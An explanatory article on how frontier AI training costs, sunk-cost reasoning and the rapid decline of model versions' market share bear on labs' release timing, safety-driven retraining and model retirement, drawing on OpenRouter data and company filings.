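# How training costs affect the timing of AI model releases and safety delays

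## What does a frontier model cost, and what does amortizing it mean?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems available when it is released. The company that builds it, usually called a lab, spends hundreds of millions of dollars or more on it before the first customer uses it. The model then earns most of its revenue within months, because customers move to newer models.

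Together, these facts suggest three ways training costs might affect what labs do. Labs might keep each model in service longer so it has more time to earn back its cost. They might release models sooner, before a rival overtakes them, even if that leaves less time for safety testing. And if a safety fault is found late, they might refuse to retrain the model. Whether any of these hypotheses is true depends largely on the difference between money a lab has already spent and money it has yet to spend.

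### From training to release

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the lab's computers process an enormous collection of text and other data, adjusting the weights step by step so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. This takes weeks or months on many thousands of specialized chips. The result is a base model, which has learned a lot about language and the world but does not yet behave like an assistant.

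Post-training turns the base model into something the lab can sell. Developers train it further on examples of good answers, then reward it for answers that people, other models or automatic checks rate highly. Much of a model's safety training, such as learning to refuse dangerous requests, happens at this stage. One base model can produce several versions, each a fixed set of trained weights that the lab releases on one date under one name. Some products even share the same underlying model. Sacra's *Anthropic*, an investor-research profile of the company, reports that this is true of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which differ in their safeguards and in who may use them. There is therefore no single correct way to divide the cost of pretraining a base model among the products built on it.

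Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, found that gains in capability increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, although more computing power in pretraining still helps. This matters for late repairs because a lab can keep its base model and repeat only part of the work if more post-training can remove the fault. If the fault comes from pretraining, the lab may have to repeat nearly all the work.

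Once a lab releases a model, it pays for inference, which means running the model to answer users. The training bill is the same whether a thousand people use the model or a billion, but inference costs money with every use. Inference also costs more per answer than it used to, since many recent models work through intermediate steps before they reply. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told Bloomberg that "it's a really big upfront cost to train the models," in an interview quoted by Research & Development World, and she described inference as an upfront cost too. That is fair for a lab that has to reserve its chips in advance, but a lab that stops serving a model can use the chips for other work, while it can't recover what it spent on training.

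### Where the money goes

Most of a lab's spending goes to final training runs, other research compute, inference and staff. Final training runs produce the weights of released models. Other research compute covers experiments, failed runs and models that are never released. Labs rarely publish the split, so most of the figures below are estimates, and some are old.

The best public data on the cost of final training runs comes from *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024). In it, Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated that the cost of chips and energy for the most expensive runs had grown about 2.4-fold each year since 2016, and projected that the largest runs would pass $1 billion by 2027. The leading American labs do not routinely publish what a single run costs, so a figure for 2026 has to come from extending that trend. Dividing $1 billion by 2.4 gives a little over $400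 million, which suggests a range of roughly $400 million to $1 billion for the largest runs of 2026, assuming the trend has held since 2024.

Final training runs appear to cost less than the rest of research compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, with roughly $5 billion going to research and development and $2 billion to inference. The final runs of released models accounted for a minority of the research and development spending. Epoch AI later made the same comparison for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that had to disclose their research spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Companies that follow the frontier might need fewer experiments and so put a larger share of their research compute into final runs. This held for MiniMax but not for Z.ai,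 and Epoch AI called the evidence from the three companies inconclusive.

The gap between research compute and final runs matters for the retraining hypothesis because a lab that retrains a model can use what it learned the first time, without repeating every experiment. A second attempt therefore costs closer to one final run than to the whole research budget, and it may cost much less than a final run if the lab can reuse the base model.

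Inference and staff costs are harder to estimate for 2026. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) sets out a method for estimating how five large developers divide the computing power they use between research and inference. That computing power differs from the chips they own, since some of them rent most of their capacity. Cottier and colleagues estimate that staff, including equity, accounted for 29 to 49 percent of the cost of developing the models they studied in detail. That share may well have changed as training runs have grown. When Epoch AI broke down spending at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai, it could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from the rest.

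*Anthropic, Adding It Up*, in the newsletter capefearadvisors, reports that OpenAI had $34 billion of costs and $13.07 billion of revenue in 2025. The figures come from audited accounts that the writer Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. Close to half of the costs were payments to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute. These payments show how much compute dominates the budget, but not how much of it went into training.

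Epoch AI cites press reports of a projected $5.2 billion loss for Anthropic in 2025, before interest, taxes and depreciation, on revenue of $4.5 billion. That implies costs of about $9.7 billion.

### What Anthropic's filing adds

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public, provided much firmer numbers on October 26, 2026. Anthropic took in $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Its operating loss was $693 million. An amended filing a week later added the third quarter, when revenue was $16.956 billion and the operating loss was $567 million, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term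 compute* (2026). Sacra gives the third-quarter compute expense and the nine-month totals.

| Period in 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Operating loss | Compute as share of operating expenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | $16.29 billion | $8.95 billion | $0.69 billion | 53% |
| Third quarter | $16.96 billion | $9.86 billion | $0.57 billion | 56% |
| First nine months | $33.24 billion | $18.81 billion | $1.26 billion | 55% |

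The shares in the last column are based on total operating expenses, which equal revenue plus the operating loss. For the third quarter, that total is $17.5 billion, which matches the figure in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The quarter was unusual because Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments, which cost it far more than its long-term contracts, and booked $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations.

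According to Sacra, Anthropic's compute line includes spending beyond serving customer requests, so subtracting it from revenue does not give the profit on each sale. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) instead describes the line as the data center capacity that runs Anthropic's models, which sounds like inference alone.

Anthropic's earlier quarters support Sacra's reading. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, calculated that the company spent $2.51 on compute and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025, and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. A company that charges mostly by usage is unlikely to have spent two and a half times its revenue on serving paying customers. Between those two quarters, revenue rose about 31-fold, from $376 million to $11.6 billion, while spending on compute and infrastructure rose about sixfold. A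 large part of that spending evidently did not grow in proportion to sales, as one would expect if it paid for research and training. Cheaper inference could also explain some of the difference.

Outsiders can't work out how much each explanation contributes. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, point out that Anthropic does not report how many tokens (the small pieces of text in which it bills most usage) its models process, or what each token costs to produce. Without those numbers, $8.945 billion is an upper limit on what the company spent on either training compute or inference in the first half of 2026, and it is not the cost of a model.

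### Money spent and money still to spend

Economists call a cost sunk when the money has been spent and can't be recovered. An avoidable cost is one the lab will pay only if it makes a particular choice. The cost of a training run is avoidable before the run starts and sunk once it ends.

Suppose a lab spends $500 million training a model, expecting to earn far more from it. Before release, a rival brings out something better, and the lab now expects its model to earn only $300 million after serving costs. With hindsight, the lab should not have trained the model, but it should still release it if the release cost, meaning the further money it must spend on evaluation and safety work to put the model out, is below $300 million. Leaving aside the release cost, the lab ends up $200 million behind if it releases the model and $500 million behind if it shelves it. The $500 million spent on training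 is the same under both choices, so it isn't a reason to prefer either.

Amortization is a way of recording the $500 million. It spreads a one-time cost over the period, or the sales, that the lab expects to repay it. Economic depreciation is the rate at which the model's earning power actually falls as it ages, whatever the accounts show. Suppose that the $300 million arrives over four quarters, mostly early, and that the lab amortizes the training cost evenly over the same year:

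| Quarter after release | Earnings after serving costs | Amortization charge | Profit or loss after the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $150 million | $125 million | $25 million |
| 2 | $90 million | $125 million | −$35 million |
| 3 | $45 million | $125 million | −$80 million |
| 4 | $15 million | $125 million | −$110 million |

The last column shows a loss from the second quarter on, after the amortization charge, but the lab should keep offering the model then because it still brings in more than it costs to serve in every quarter. Withdrawing it would forfeit $150 million and recover none of the training cost. The lab should retire the model when its revenue no longer covers the cost of serving it, or when the same chips could earn more running something else. The amortization charge should not affect that decision. A longer schedule would reduce the quarterly charge and the reported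 losses without increasing revenue.

A rational firm counts the expected cost of training before it trains, and ignores that cost once it has paid it. Let *E* be what the lab expects the model to earn after serving costs, *C* the release cost and *T* the training cost. The lab should train the model if *E* − *C* is greater than *T*. Once the model is finished, the lab should release it if *E* is greater than *C*, regardless of *T*. Training costs that the lab has yet to pay can still affect the timing of releases. A lab that expects its next run to be very expensive may plan fewer runs, which would space out its releases and leave each version in service longer.

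Retraining is different because the lab has to pay again. If the lab finds a safety fault in its $500 million model shortly before release, it can repair the model, release it with the fault, or cancel the release. Let *R* be the cost of the repair, *D* the profit lost through the delay, and *H* the amount the lab expects to lose by releasing the faulty model, through departing customers, lawsuits, fines, and harm to other people to the extent that the lab takes it into account. Repairing the model makes more sense than releasing it with the fault when *H* is greater than *R* + *D*, and more sense than cancelling only when *E* − *C* is greater than *R* + *D*.

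If only a complete new run will fix the fault, *R* is about $500 million, and no lab would spend that on a model that will earn $300 million. It would release the model with the fault or cancel it. If $50 million of extra post-training is enough, repairing the model is much better than cancelling it, unless the delay is very costly. Whether repair is also better than releasing the model with the fault depends on *H*, and a lab that gives little weight to harm to outsiders will set *H* low. The original $500 million doesn't affect any of these comparisons.

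The cost of the last run is a good guide to the cost of the next one, which makes a lab's motives hard to identify. A lab that declines to repeat a $500 million run may be reluctant to write off money it has already spent, or it may simply be unwilling to spend another $500 million. Either motive would make refusals more common as runs become more expensive, so a refusal alone is little evidence of which one is at work. Better evidence comes from cases where past and future costs differ greatly, such as a very expensive model that can be repaired quickly and cheaply. A lab that ignores sunk costs has no more reason to resist that repair than if the model had been cheap to train.

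## How fast does a released model lose its earning power, and does it repay its cost?

Whether a lab should train, repair or retire a model depends on how much the model will earn and how soon. Labs report revenue for the whole company, so their accounts don't show what each version earns. The most detailed evidence comes from *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026), which tracks sales of individual versions on OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from nearly every major developer.

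### Half the share gone in twelve weeks

A software company that buys access to models through OpenRouter pays the developer's posted price plus a small fee, and can switch models by changing one setting in its code. OpenRouter publishes how many tokens each model processes. Zhang and colleagues reconstructed the weekly figures from February 2024 to October 2026, mostly from archived copies of the marketplace's web pages. They multiplied tokens by prices to estimate each model version's revenue and its share of all revenue on the platform.

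Their main results concern 62 frontier versions, those in the top tenth for capability among all models on sale when they were released. Customers need a few weeks to adopt a new model, so the measurements start in a version's fourth week. From that point, the median frontier version lost half its revenue share within twelve weeks and three quarters within twenty. After a year, it had about 4 percent of its starting share left.

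The study measures these losses in log points, a unit of proportional change. A fall of one log point leaves about 37 percent of the starting value. The central estimate is a fall of 3.2 log points a year, or about 96 percent. Other ways of measuring the decline gave 2.4 to 3.6 log points, or 91 to 97 percent. The lowest estimate covers only versions still on sale after a year, so it leaves out those that developers withdrew sooner.

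GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, followed the usual pattern. It climbed to 18 percent of paid revenue but had fallen below 1 percent a year after launch. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell more abruptly. It held more than 80 percent in early 2025, then lost three quarters of that share within four weeks when Anthropic released its successor and rivals released comparable models.

These declines come from customers leaving older versions, not from wear and tear or price cuts. A version's weights never change, and developers rarely change its price after launch. The price of a given level of capability still fell by about 71 percent a year, because new versions offered more for the money.

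### Who takes the lost share

Zhang and colleagues attribute about 80 percent of the first-year loss to newer versions from rival companies, and 10 to 14 percent to newer versions from the same developer.

Tracking a model's share after each rival release would not have been enough to establish this, because rivals release models so often. The four leading versions that the study examines most closely each faced between 48 and 74 comparable or better rival releases. An existing version's share fell by an average of 0.26 log points in the four weeks after such a release, and by 0.24 in the few four-week periods without one.

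The researchers instead looked at which products gained share. They assumed that a version at least 26 weeks old whose price had not changed keeps the same appeal, so it loses share only when the alternatives improve. The size of that loss shows how much the alternatives have improved in total, and the researchers divided this improvement among the products that had gained share.

The result depends on the minimum age assumed. Rivals account for 76 to 90 percent of the loss if the minimum is anywhere between 12 and 45 weeks, but only 53 percent if it is 52 weeks. The sample is also small. Only 28 of the frontier versions could be followed for a full year, and the 95 percent interval runs from 63 to 112 percent. (It can exceed 100 because other influences may raise a version's share.) Customers who already use one company's models may also find its next version the easiest to adopt. Allowing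 for this raised the portion of the loss attributed to a developer's own successors to about a third, while rivals still accounted for 79 percent. Competition from other companies is probably the main cause, but "four fifths" is a rough figure.

If rivals are the main cause, a lab can't do much to protect an expensive model by holding back its successor, because most of the customers would leave anyway.

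### Why share decays at a predictable rate

The study explains the decline with a standard model of how buyers choose between products. Each version has a weight that increases with its capability, and its market share is its weight divided by the sum of the weights of all versions on offer. If *θ* is the sensitivity of demand to capability, a version that is one unit more capable than another, and otherwise identical, has a share *e*^*θ* times as large.

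After release, a version's own weight stays the same while the sum keeps growing, because rivals keep releasing better models. If *s* is the version's share and the capability of everything else on offer grows by *g* units a year, the version's share decays at this rate, in log points a year:

*θ* × (1 − *s*) × *g*

The rate includes the factor 1 − *s* because the version's own part of the sum does not grow. For a version with a small share, the rate is close to *θ* × *g*, which is the sensitivity of demand to capability times the growth of rivals' capability.

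Zhang and colleagues measured capability with benchmark scores, in units of one standard deviation across the models on sale. They estimated *θ* at 2.74, so a one-unit lead multiplies a version's share by about fifteen. The frontier advanced by 1.03 units a year, and the average frontier version held 1.6 percent of the market in its first year. The formula gives 2.74 × 0.984 × 1.03, or 2.78 log points a year. Without using *θ* or *g*, the researchers also measured the share that other products took from these versions and got 2.56 log points a year.

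The formula does not include the cost of training. A more expensive run may produce a more capable model, which starts with a larger share, but that share then decays at nearly the same rate as a cheaper model's.

How fast a model decays depends on what customers use it for. OpenRouter sorts requests into twelve uses, eight of which appear below. Decay here means the fall in a version's share of the tokens within each use.

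| Use | Share of classified tokens | Weeks to lose half | Sensitivity to capability (*θ*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 51% | 9 | 3.0 |
| Technology | 22% | 14 | 2.1 |
| Science | 10% | 15 | 1.7 |
| Role-play | 10% | 29 | 2.2 |
| Finance | 3% | 19 | 2.2 |
| Legal | 1% | 22 | 1.5 |
| Translation | 1% | No decay | 1.8 |
| Health | 1% | 38 | 1.6 |

Programming customers care most about capability, presumably because a coding agent fails when its model fails. They also leave fastest, and since programming makes up half the classified traffic, this pulls the platform-wide figure towards nine weeks.

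Across the twelve uses, the formula is right on average. A line fitted to measured decay plotted against predicted decay has a slope of 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect match. For versions released after the period used to estimate *θ*, the slope is 1.03, but the interval is wide, from 0.63 to 1.38. The formula can be well off for a single use. Programming shares decayed 38 percent faster than predicted, and role-play shares decayed 38 percent slower.

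The formula fails most clearly for translation. It predicts that a version would lose half its share in about 22 weeks, but the data show no decline. The researchers attribute this to translation customers continuing to adopt a new version for most of its first year, which hides any later decay. Customers also seem content with old models. In 2026, versions more than a year old handled 12 percent of translation tokens, compared with 0.2 percent of programming tokens.

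### A falling share in a growing market

A version that loses 96 percent of its market share can lose a much smaller part of its revenue if the market is growing. Paid revenue on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold between the typical frontier version's 4th week and its 52nd. Among versions still on sale in week 52, the median version earned only 8 percent less than in week 4.

That figure is probably too favorable, because OpenRouter grew faster than the large labs did. Zhang and colleagues put growth in total revenue at 1.1 log points a year for OpenAI and 1.5 for Anthropic, so revenue roughly tripled each year at OpenAI and rose about 4.5-fold at Anthropic. The median version's share fell by 2.6 log points over the same period of its life. With Anthropic's growth rate, the version's revenue would fall by 1.1 log points, or 67 percent. With OpenAI's, it would fall by 1.5 log points, or 78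 percent.

Anthropic has at times grown much faster than that. On Parekh's figures, its revenue rose about 31-fold between the first quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, or 2.7 log points a year. That is enough to offset a typical version's entire loss of share, so the version could hold its revenue for a year. Growth then slowed to 46 percent in the third quarter of 2026, or about 1.5 log points a year. At that rate, the same version could lose two thirds of its revenue in a year.

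The customers in this data are also the ones most likely to switch models. Developers use a marketplace like OpenRouter partly so they can switch easily, and its largest customers are coding agents and other agents that process enormous numbers of tokens. Even these customers take about five and a half weeks to complete half of their response to a new release. The data exclude large companies with negotiated contracts, which have to test a new version against their own systems and tend to switch more slowly.

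The OpenRouter data also excludes labs' own apps, such as ChatGPT. In these apps, the lab usually makes a new version the default on release day, so the old version loses traffic at least as fast as it does on OpenRouter. But the lab keeps the customers, and their revenue passes to the new version.

According to Sacra, about 11,900 customers that each generated at least $100,000 over twelve months accounted for 74 percent of Anthropic's revenue. That group could include both coding-tool companies that switch easily and large enterprises that don't, so it is hard to say how far OpenRouter's decay rates apply to Anthropic as a whole. They are best read as the rates for revenue that rivals can easily win.

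### How much a version must earn to repay its cost

Zhang and colleagues use the decay curve to derive a payback condition. *R* is a version's run-rate four weeks after release, meaning that week's revenue multiplied by 52. The lifetime multiple *M* is the version's lifetime revenue, discounted at 10 percent a year, divided by *R*. Because the version's share decays, *M* is 0.40 in a market that isn't growing, so the version's discounted lifetime revenue equals about five months of revenue at its early pace.

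Inference takes part of that revenue, and the gross margin *m* is the fraction left over. If *T* is the cost the version has to repay, it does so when

*m* × *M* × *R* ≥ *T*

Dividing *T* by *m* × *M* gives the run-rate the version needs. The table shows this as a multiple of *T*, for the 60 percent margin used in the study and for a 30 percent margin, which is closer to estimates for OpenAI in 2025.

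| Market growth per year | Lifetime multiple *M* | Run-rate needed at 60% margin | Run-rate needed at 30% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 4.2 × cost | 8.3 × cost |
| 1 log point (2.7-fold) | 0.53 | 3.1 × cost | 6.3 × cost |
| 1.5 log points (4.5-fold) | 0.65 | 2.6 × cost | 5.1 × cost |
| 2.53 log points (OpenRouter's pace) | 1.20 | 1.4 × cost | 2.8 × cost |

If the market grows about as fast as the labs' own revenue, a version with a 60 percent margin needs annualized revenue of 2.6 to 3.1 times its cost within a month of launch to repay that cost. For a $500 million final training run, that is $1.3 billion to $1.6 billion a year.

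That was a demanding target in mid-2025, when OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $10 billion, but it is less demanding now. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $68 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A version could repay a $1 billion run, the top of the range suggested earlier for 2026, by bringing in less than 5 percent of that revenue.

The margin is the weakest input. The study has no margin data for the closed models that the leading labs sell, so it used models with public weights, comparing each developer's price with the cheapest outside host's. The median margin was 73 percent, but the middle half of the observations ranged from 20 to 83 percent. The lifetime multiple may also be too high. When Zhang and colleagues divided labs' reported revenue among 52 versions by their OpenRouter shares, the median version earned 0.41 times its early run-rate over its life, which is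 close to the figure for a market with no growth.

### Does each model make money?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that models do repay their cost but that company accounts obscure this. In his simplified example, a company trains a model every year that costs ten times as much as the last, and each model brings in twice its training cost the year after. He gave the example in August 2025 on a podcast hosted by Stripe co-founder John Collison (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on designing AGI-pilled products*), and Dubach quotes it at length in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*.

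| Year | Cost of training the next model | Revenue from last year's model | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.1 billion | None | −$0.1 billion |
| 2024 | $1 billion | $0.2 billion | −$0.8 billion |
| 2025 | $10 billion | $2 billion | −$8 billion |

The losses grow each year even though revenue from each model is double its training cost. But the example leaves out the cost of inference. At a gross margin of 50 percent, each model would only break even, and at 30 percent each would lose money.

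Amodei gave another example, which included the cost of inference, in an early 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. A model costs $1 billion to train and $1 billion to run, and earns $4 billion, for a profit of $2 billion. Meanwhile, the company spends $10 billion training the next model. "Each model makes money, but the company loses money," he said. He stressed that the numbers were illustrative and did not describe Anthropic.

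Dubach points out that the argument holds only if customers keep paying enough extra for each new model to justify a tenfold increase in cost. Cheaper open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, must also stay far enough behind. The gap between the frontier and the best open-weight model narrowed from 0.76 to 0.39 units of capability between early 2024 and May 2026, by Zhang and colleagues' measure.

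Patel objected that a lab can't treat the next model as optional. If it stopped training, he said, it would be profitable for two months and then lose its margins because it no longer had the best model. The decay formula supports the objection but suggests a slower decline. If a developer with 27 percent of the market stopped releasing models while rivals continued, its share would fall by 2.07 log points a year under the formula, a loss of about 29 percent of that share in two months and 87 percent in a year.

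### The GPT-5 test

Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) tested the claim on GPT-5 in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, a collaboration between Epoch AI and the technology newsletter Exponential View. They estimated what OpenAI earned while GPT-5 was its main model, from August 7, 2025, when GPT-5 was released, until GPT-5.2 replaced it on December 11. OpenAI does not publish financial results for individual models, so they counted everything it sold in that period, including older models.

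The revised estimates of March 2026 put OpenAI's revenue over those four months at about $6 billion and its spending on inference, for free and paying users, at about $4 billion. That left about $2 billion of gross profit, a margin of roughly 30 percent. Staff who worked on running the models cost about another $1 billion, marketing $0.5 billion, and legal and office expenses $0.2 billion. After those expenses, OpenAI roughly broke even before research and development.

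Deciding how much research and development to charge to GPT-5 was harder. Sevilla and colleagues counted only what OpenAI spent between April 2025, when it released its earlier reasoning model o3, and GPT-5's launch in August. That was about $5 billion of an estimated $15 billion for the year. On this count, four months of sales earned back well under half the cost of the preceding four months of development.

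Both windows are somewhat arbitrary. Work on GPT-5 must have begun before April, but some of the $5 billion surely went to later models. GPT-5 also kept earning after December 11. If it lost share at OpenRouter's typical rate in a flat market, about a third of its revenue would have come after that date, and including it would raise gross profit to about $3 billion. But the estimate already includes sales of older models, which partly makes up for the missing months. Reasonable changes to the windows would narrow the gap but not close it.

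OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 show the same revenue as the study and, according to capefearadvisors, an operating loss of $20.92 billion, so they don't suggest that the study was too pessimistic.

### Two meanings of cost

Amodei's claim and the GPT-5 result can both be right, because they may be based on different costs. His example uses the cost of training each model, while the GPT-5 study uses the cost of several months of the lab's entire research and development.

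In an appendix to the depreciation study, Zhang and colleagues report that they found estimates of the final training run's cost for ten closed versions. At a 60 percent margin, the median version's lifetime gross profit was 2.6 times that cost, with a range from 0.1 to 28 times. At a 30 percent margin, the median would fall to 1.3. Most of the cost estimates are uncertain, but the typical version seems to have repaid its final run, though only narrowly if margins were low.

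In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each spent more than ten times as much on research compute as the estimated cost of the final runs behind that year's versions. Amodei could fairly reply that much of this spending was for future models, and that a model on sale in 2025 should be compared with research spending from 2024. Spending on research compute roughly doubled between those years at OpenAI and rose about 2.7-fold at Anthropic, so using the 2024 amounts lowers the ratio to at least about 5 at OpenAI and 3.6 at Anthropic. Both still exceed the median version's 2.6, although comparing the median version with a lab's total spending is crude, because a few very successful versions can earn most of the money.

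The claim that each model makes money is roughly true for the models of 2025 if the cost includes only the final training run, but probably false if it also includes all the research behind the model.

Anthropic's results for 2026 look considerably better. In the first nine months of the year, its revenue exceeded all its spending on compute and infrastructure, including research compute, by $14.4 billion, more than three times what it spent on research compute in all of 2025 ($4.1 billion). Staff and other expenses used up the surplus, and some of the versions on sale also drew on research done in 2026, so the surplus does not prove that each version repaid its full development cost. But the company's operating loss was under 4 percent of revenue while it was also paying to develop its next models. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in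 the first half of the year.

Repaying costs on this scale depends on continued growth. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion. According to Sacra, the ratio of revenue to compute and infrastructure expense fell from 2.08 in the second quarter to 1.72 in the third, mainly because of expensive short-term compute. If the market stopped growing, the lifetime multiple would drop from 0.65 to 0.40, and each new version would need a run-rate about 60 percent higher to repay the same cost.

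### What outlasts the version

Charging all research compute to the versions on sale overstates their cost, because a lab reuses much of that work in its next release, including data, training methods, infrastructure and often the base model. Zhang and colleagues treat this accumulated capability as a separate asset that loses value only as rivals catch up.

To estimate how fast that happens, they found 47 jumps, meaning releases that improved a developer's position against the five leading developers. The average lead was 0.51 units of capability in the month of release, 0.33 six months later and 0.20 after a year. The lead shrank by about 0.5 to 0.7 log points a year, depending on how they defined a jump, so a lab loses 40 to 50 percent of its lead in a year, compared with the 96 percent of market share that a single version loses. The estimate is imprecise, and one version has a 90 percent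 interval from 0.17 to 1.42 log points.

No lab discloses how much of its research spending builds lasting capability and how much goes into a single version. Zhang and colleagues tried splits that assigned 10 to 100 percent of research compute to individual versions. For each split, they subtracted the depreciation it implied and the cost of inference from each company's 2025 revenue. With capability losing value at 0.65 log points a year, OpenAI fell short by $0.6 billion to $3.2 billion and Anthropic by $0.2 billion to $1.6 billion, before staff and other costs. OpenAI would have had a surplus without the cost of inference for free users. Both shortfalls were smallest when most of the research went into lasting capability.

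The split also means that a lab that cancels or withdraws a version loses that version's remaining revenue, most of which would have come within months, but keeps the data and methods, and usually the base model too.

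## Do large training costs keep models in service longer?

The money a lab spends on training a model is a sunk cost, so it should not affect when the lab retires the model. A lab that has spent $1 billion might still want to keep selling the model until it recovers that money.

### When a version is worth serving

A lab should serve a version for as long as its revenue exceeds the cost of serving it plus the profit that the same chips would make on another model. If *r* is the version's revenue over some period, *c* the cost of serving it and *o* the profit the chips would make elsewhere, the lab should keep the version while

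*r* > *c* + *o*

A lab has to keep some chips and engineers ready for each version, however few people use it, so *c* and *o* don't shrink in exact proportion to traffic. If they did, a version that was once worth serving could stay worth serving forever. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025) says that the cost and complexity of keeping models available rise roughly in line with the number of models.

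The following numbers are invented. Keeping a model version available costs $4 million a quarter, plus 40 cents for every dollar of revenue it brings in. If its chips ran a newer model instead, they would earn a profit equal to half that cost.

| Quarter after release | Revenue | Serving cost | Chips' profit elsewhere | Gain from keeping the version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 million | $44 million | $22 million | $34 million |
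| 2 | $50 million | $24 million | $12 million | $14 million |
| 3 | $20 million | $12 million | $6 million | $2 million |
| 4 | $10 million | $8 million | $4 million | −$2 million |
| 5 | $5 million | $6 million | $3 million | −$4 million |

The lab should retire this version after the third quarter, even though in the fourth quarter it would still bring in $2 million more than it costs to serve. This is true whether the version cost $50 million or $5 billion to train.

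The value of the chips matters more. The lab should serve the version for four quarters if the chips would otherwise sit idle, but for only two if a shortage doubles what they could earn elsewhere. Labs also need chips to train their next models, so an expensive training program could shorten how long older versions stay in service. Anthropic was short of chips in the third quarter of 2026, when it paid high prices for short-term compute.

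The revenue in the rule is the revenue the lab would lose by retiring the version. That amount is much smaller than the version's sales if most customers would move to the lab's newer model. It can exceed those sales if angry customers would also cancel other purchases.

### How long versions last

Most labs sell models through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to a model. Labs often offer each version as a snapshot, with fixed weights and a date in its name. Zhang and colleagues collected the retirement schedules for 141 text-model snapshots and found a median service life of 16 months, after allowing for snapshots still on sale. The median was 18 months for OpenAI, 16 for Anthropic, 11 for Mistral and 10 for Google. Google's figure is less reliable because its schedule no longer lists models retired before November 2025.

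Model versions lose most of their share of OpenRouter revenue long before they are retired. Developers issued the final retirement notice a median of 11 months after release. By then, the typical version retained 2.5 percent of its peak share and had earned 88 percent of its lifetime revenue on the platform. Retired versions stayed in service for a median of eight months after their share fell below a tenth of its peak.

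The decay rate from the OpenRouter data suggests that this long tail would do little to help a lab earn its money back. Sevilla and colleagues point out that a lab could in theory recover any development cost by running a model for long enough, but competitors may overtake the model first. If a version's share falls at the OpenRouter rate of 3.2 log points a year, serving it forever instead of stopping after 16 months would add only about 1 percent to its revenue in a flat market, or about 12 percent in a market growing by 1.5 log points a year. The lab would also have to pay to keep the version available all that time.

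The tail may still be profitable for a while. If the market had grown for ten months as fast as OpenAI's or Anthropic's total sales, a version with 2.5 percent of its peak share would earn about 6 to 9 percent of its peak revenue. That could be enough to justify the few chips it needs. So a long tail alone is not evidence that labs keep old models in service because of sunk training costs.

### Do expensive versions last longer?

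If large training costs extended service lives, expensive models should outlast cheap ones. Anthropic doesn't publish each model's training cost, but it sells models in three sizes (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, from smallest to largest), and larger models generally cost more to train. The table gives the months between the date in each snapshot's name and the snapshot's retirement, calculated from Anthropic's *Model deprecations* as it stood on December 3, 2026.

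| Generation | Haiku | Sonnet | Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 (early 2024) | 25 | 17 | 22 |
| Claude 3.5 and 3.7 (2024–25) | 16 | 16, 12 and 12 | None |
| Claude 4 and 4.1 (2025) | None | 13 | 13 and 12 |
| Claude 4.5 (late 2025) | At least 16 | 14 | 15 |

Haiku 4.5 is still on sale with no retirement date, and Anthropic's minimum notice period means it will last at least 16 months. Opus 4.5 is due to retire in January 2027. In both generations that included all three sizes, the smallest model lasts longest. Service lives have also become shorter since Claude 3, while the cost of the largest training runs across the industry has probably more than doubled each year.

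These are only a few models from one company, and faster releases could hide a small effect of training costs. But OpenAI's schedule doesn't show the expected pattern either. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 and its much smaller relatives, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, on the same day, December 11, 2026. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) lists GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest GPT-4.1 model, for shutdown in October 2026. The larger GPT-4.1 models have until January 2027.

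Comparing how long the same model lasts in ChatGPT and in the API is a better test. GPT-5 left ChatGPT after six months but will have spent 16 months in the API. GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT after four months, in March 2026, and should last nearly 17 months in the API. OpenAI trained each model once for both uses, so training costs can't explain why it stays in the API so much longer.

The difference probably comes from how hard it is for customers to switch models. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT, existing conversations automatically continued on a newer model, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. Subscribers kept paying OpenAI, so it had little revenue to lose. A business that has built software around a model in the API has to switch the software to a new model itself.

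### Migration work and promised notice

Zhang and colleagues write that a customer has to test the new version on its own tasks and adapt its software before it gains anything from switching. A company that processes huge numbers of tokens can recover this cost within weeks, but a small customer may never do so. The remaining customers of an old version therefore probably include many for whom switching isn't worth the effort.

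Some customers have also fine-tuned a model (trained it further on their own examples). OpenAI shuts down these custom versions together with the model they came from. It is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning service to new jobs in January 2027, so customers can't count on repeating the work there. In a November 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asked the company to keep GPT-4.1 until there is a "Genuine Behavioral Replacement."

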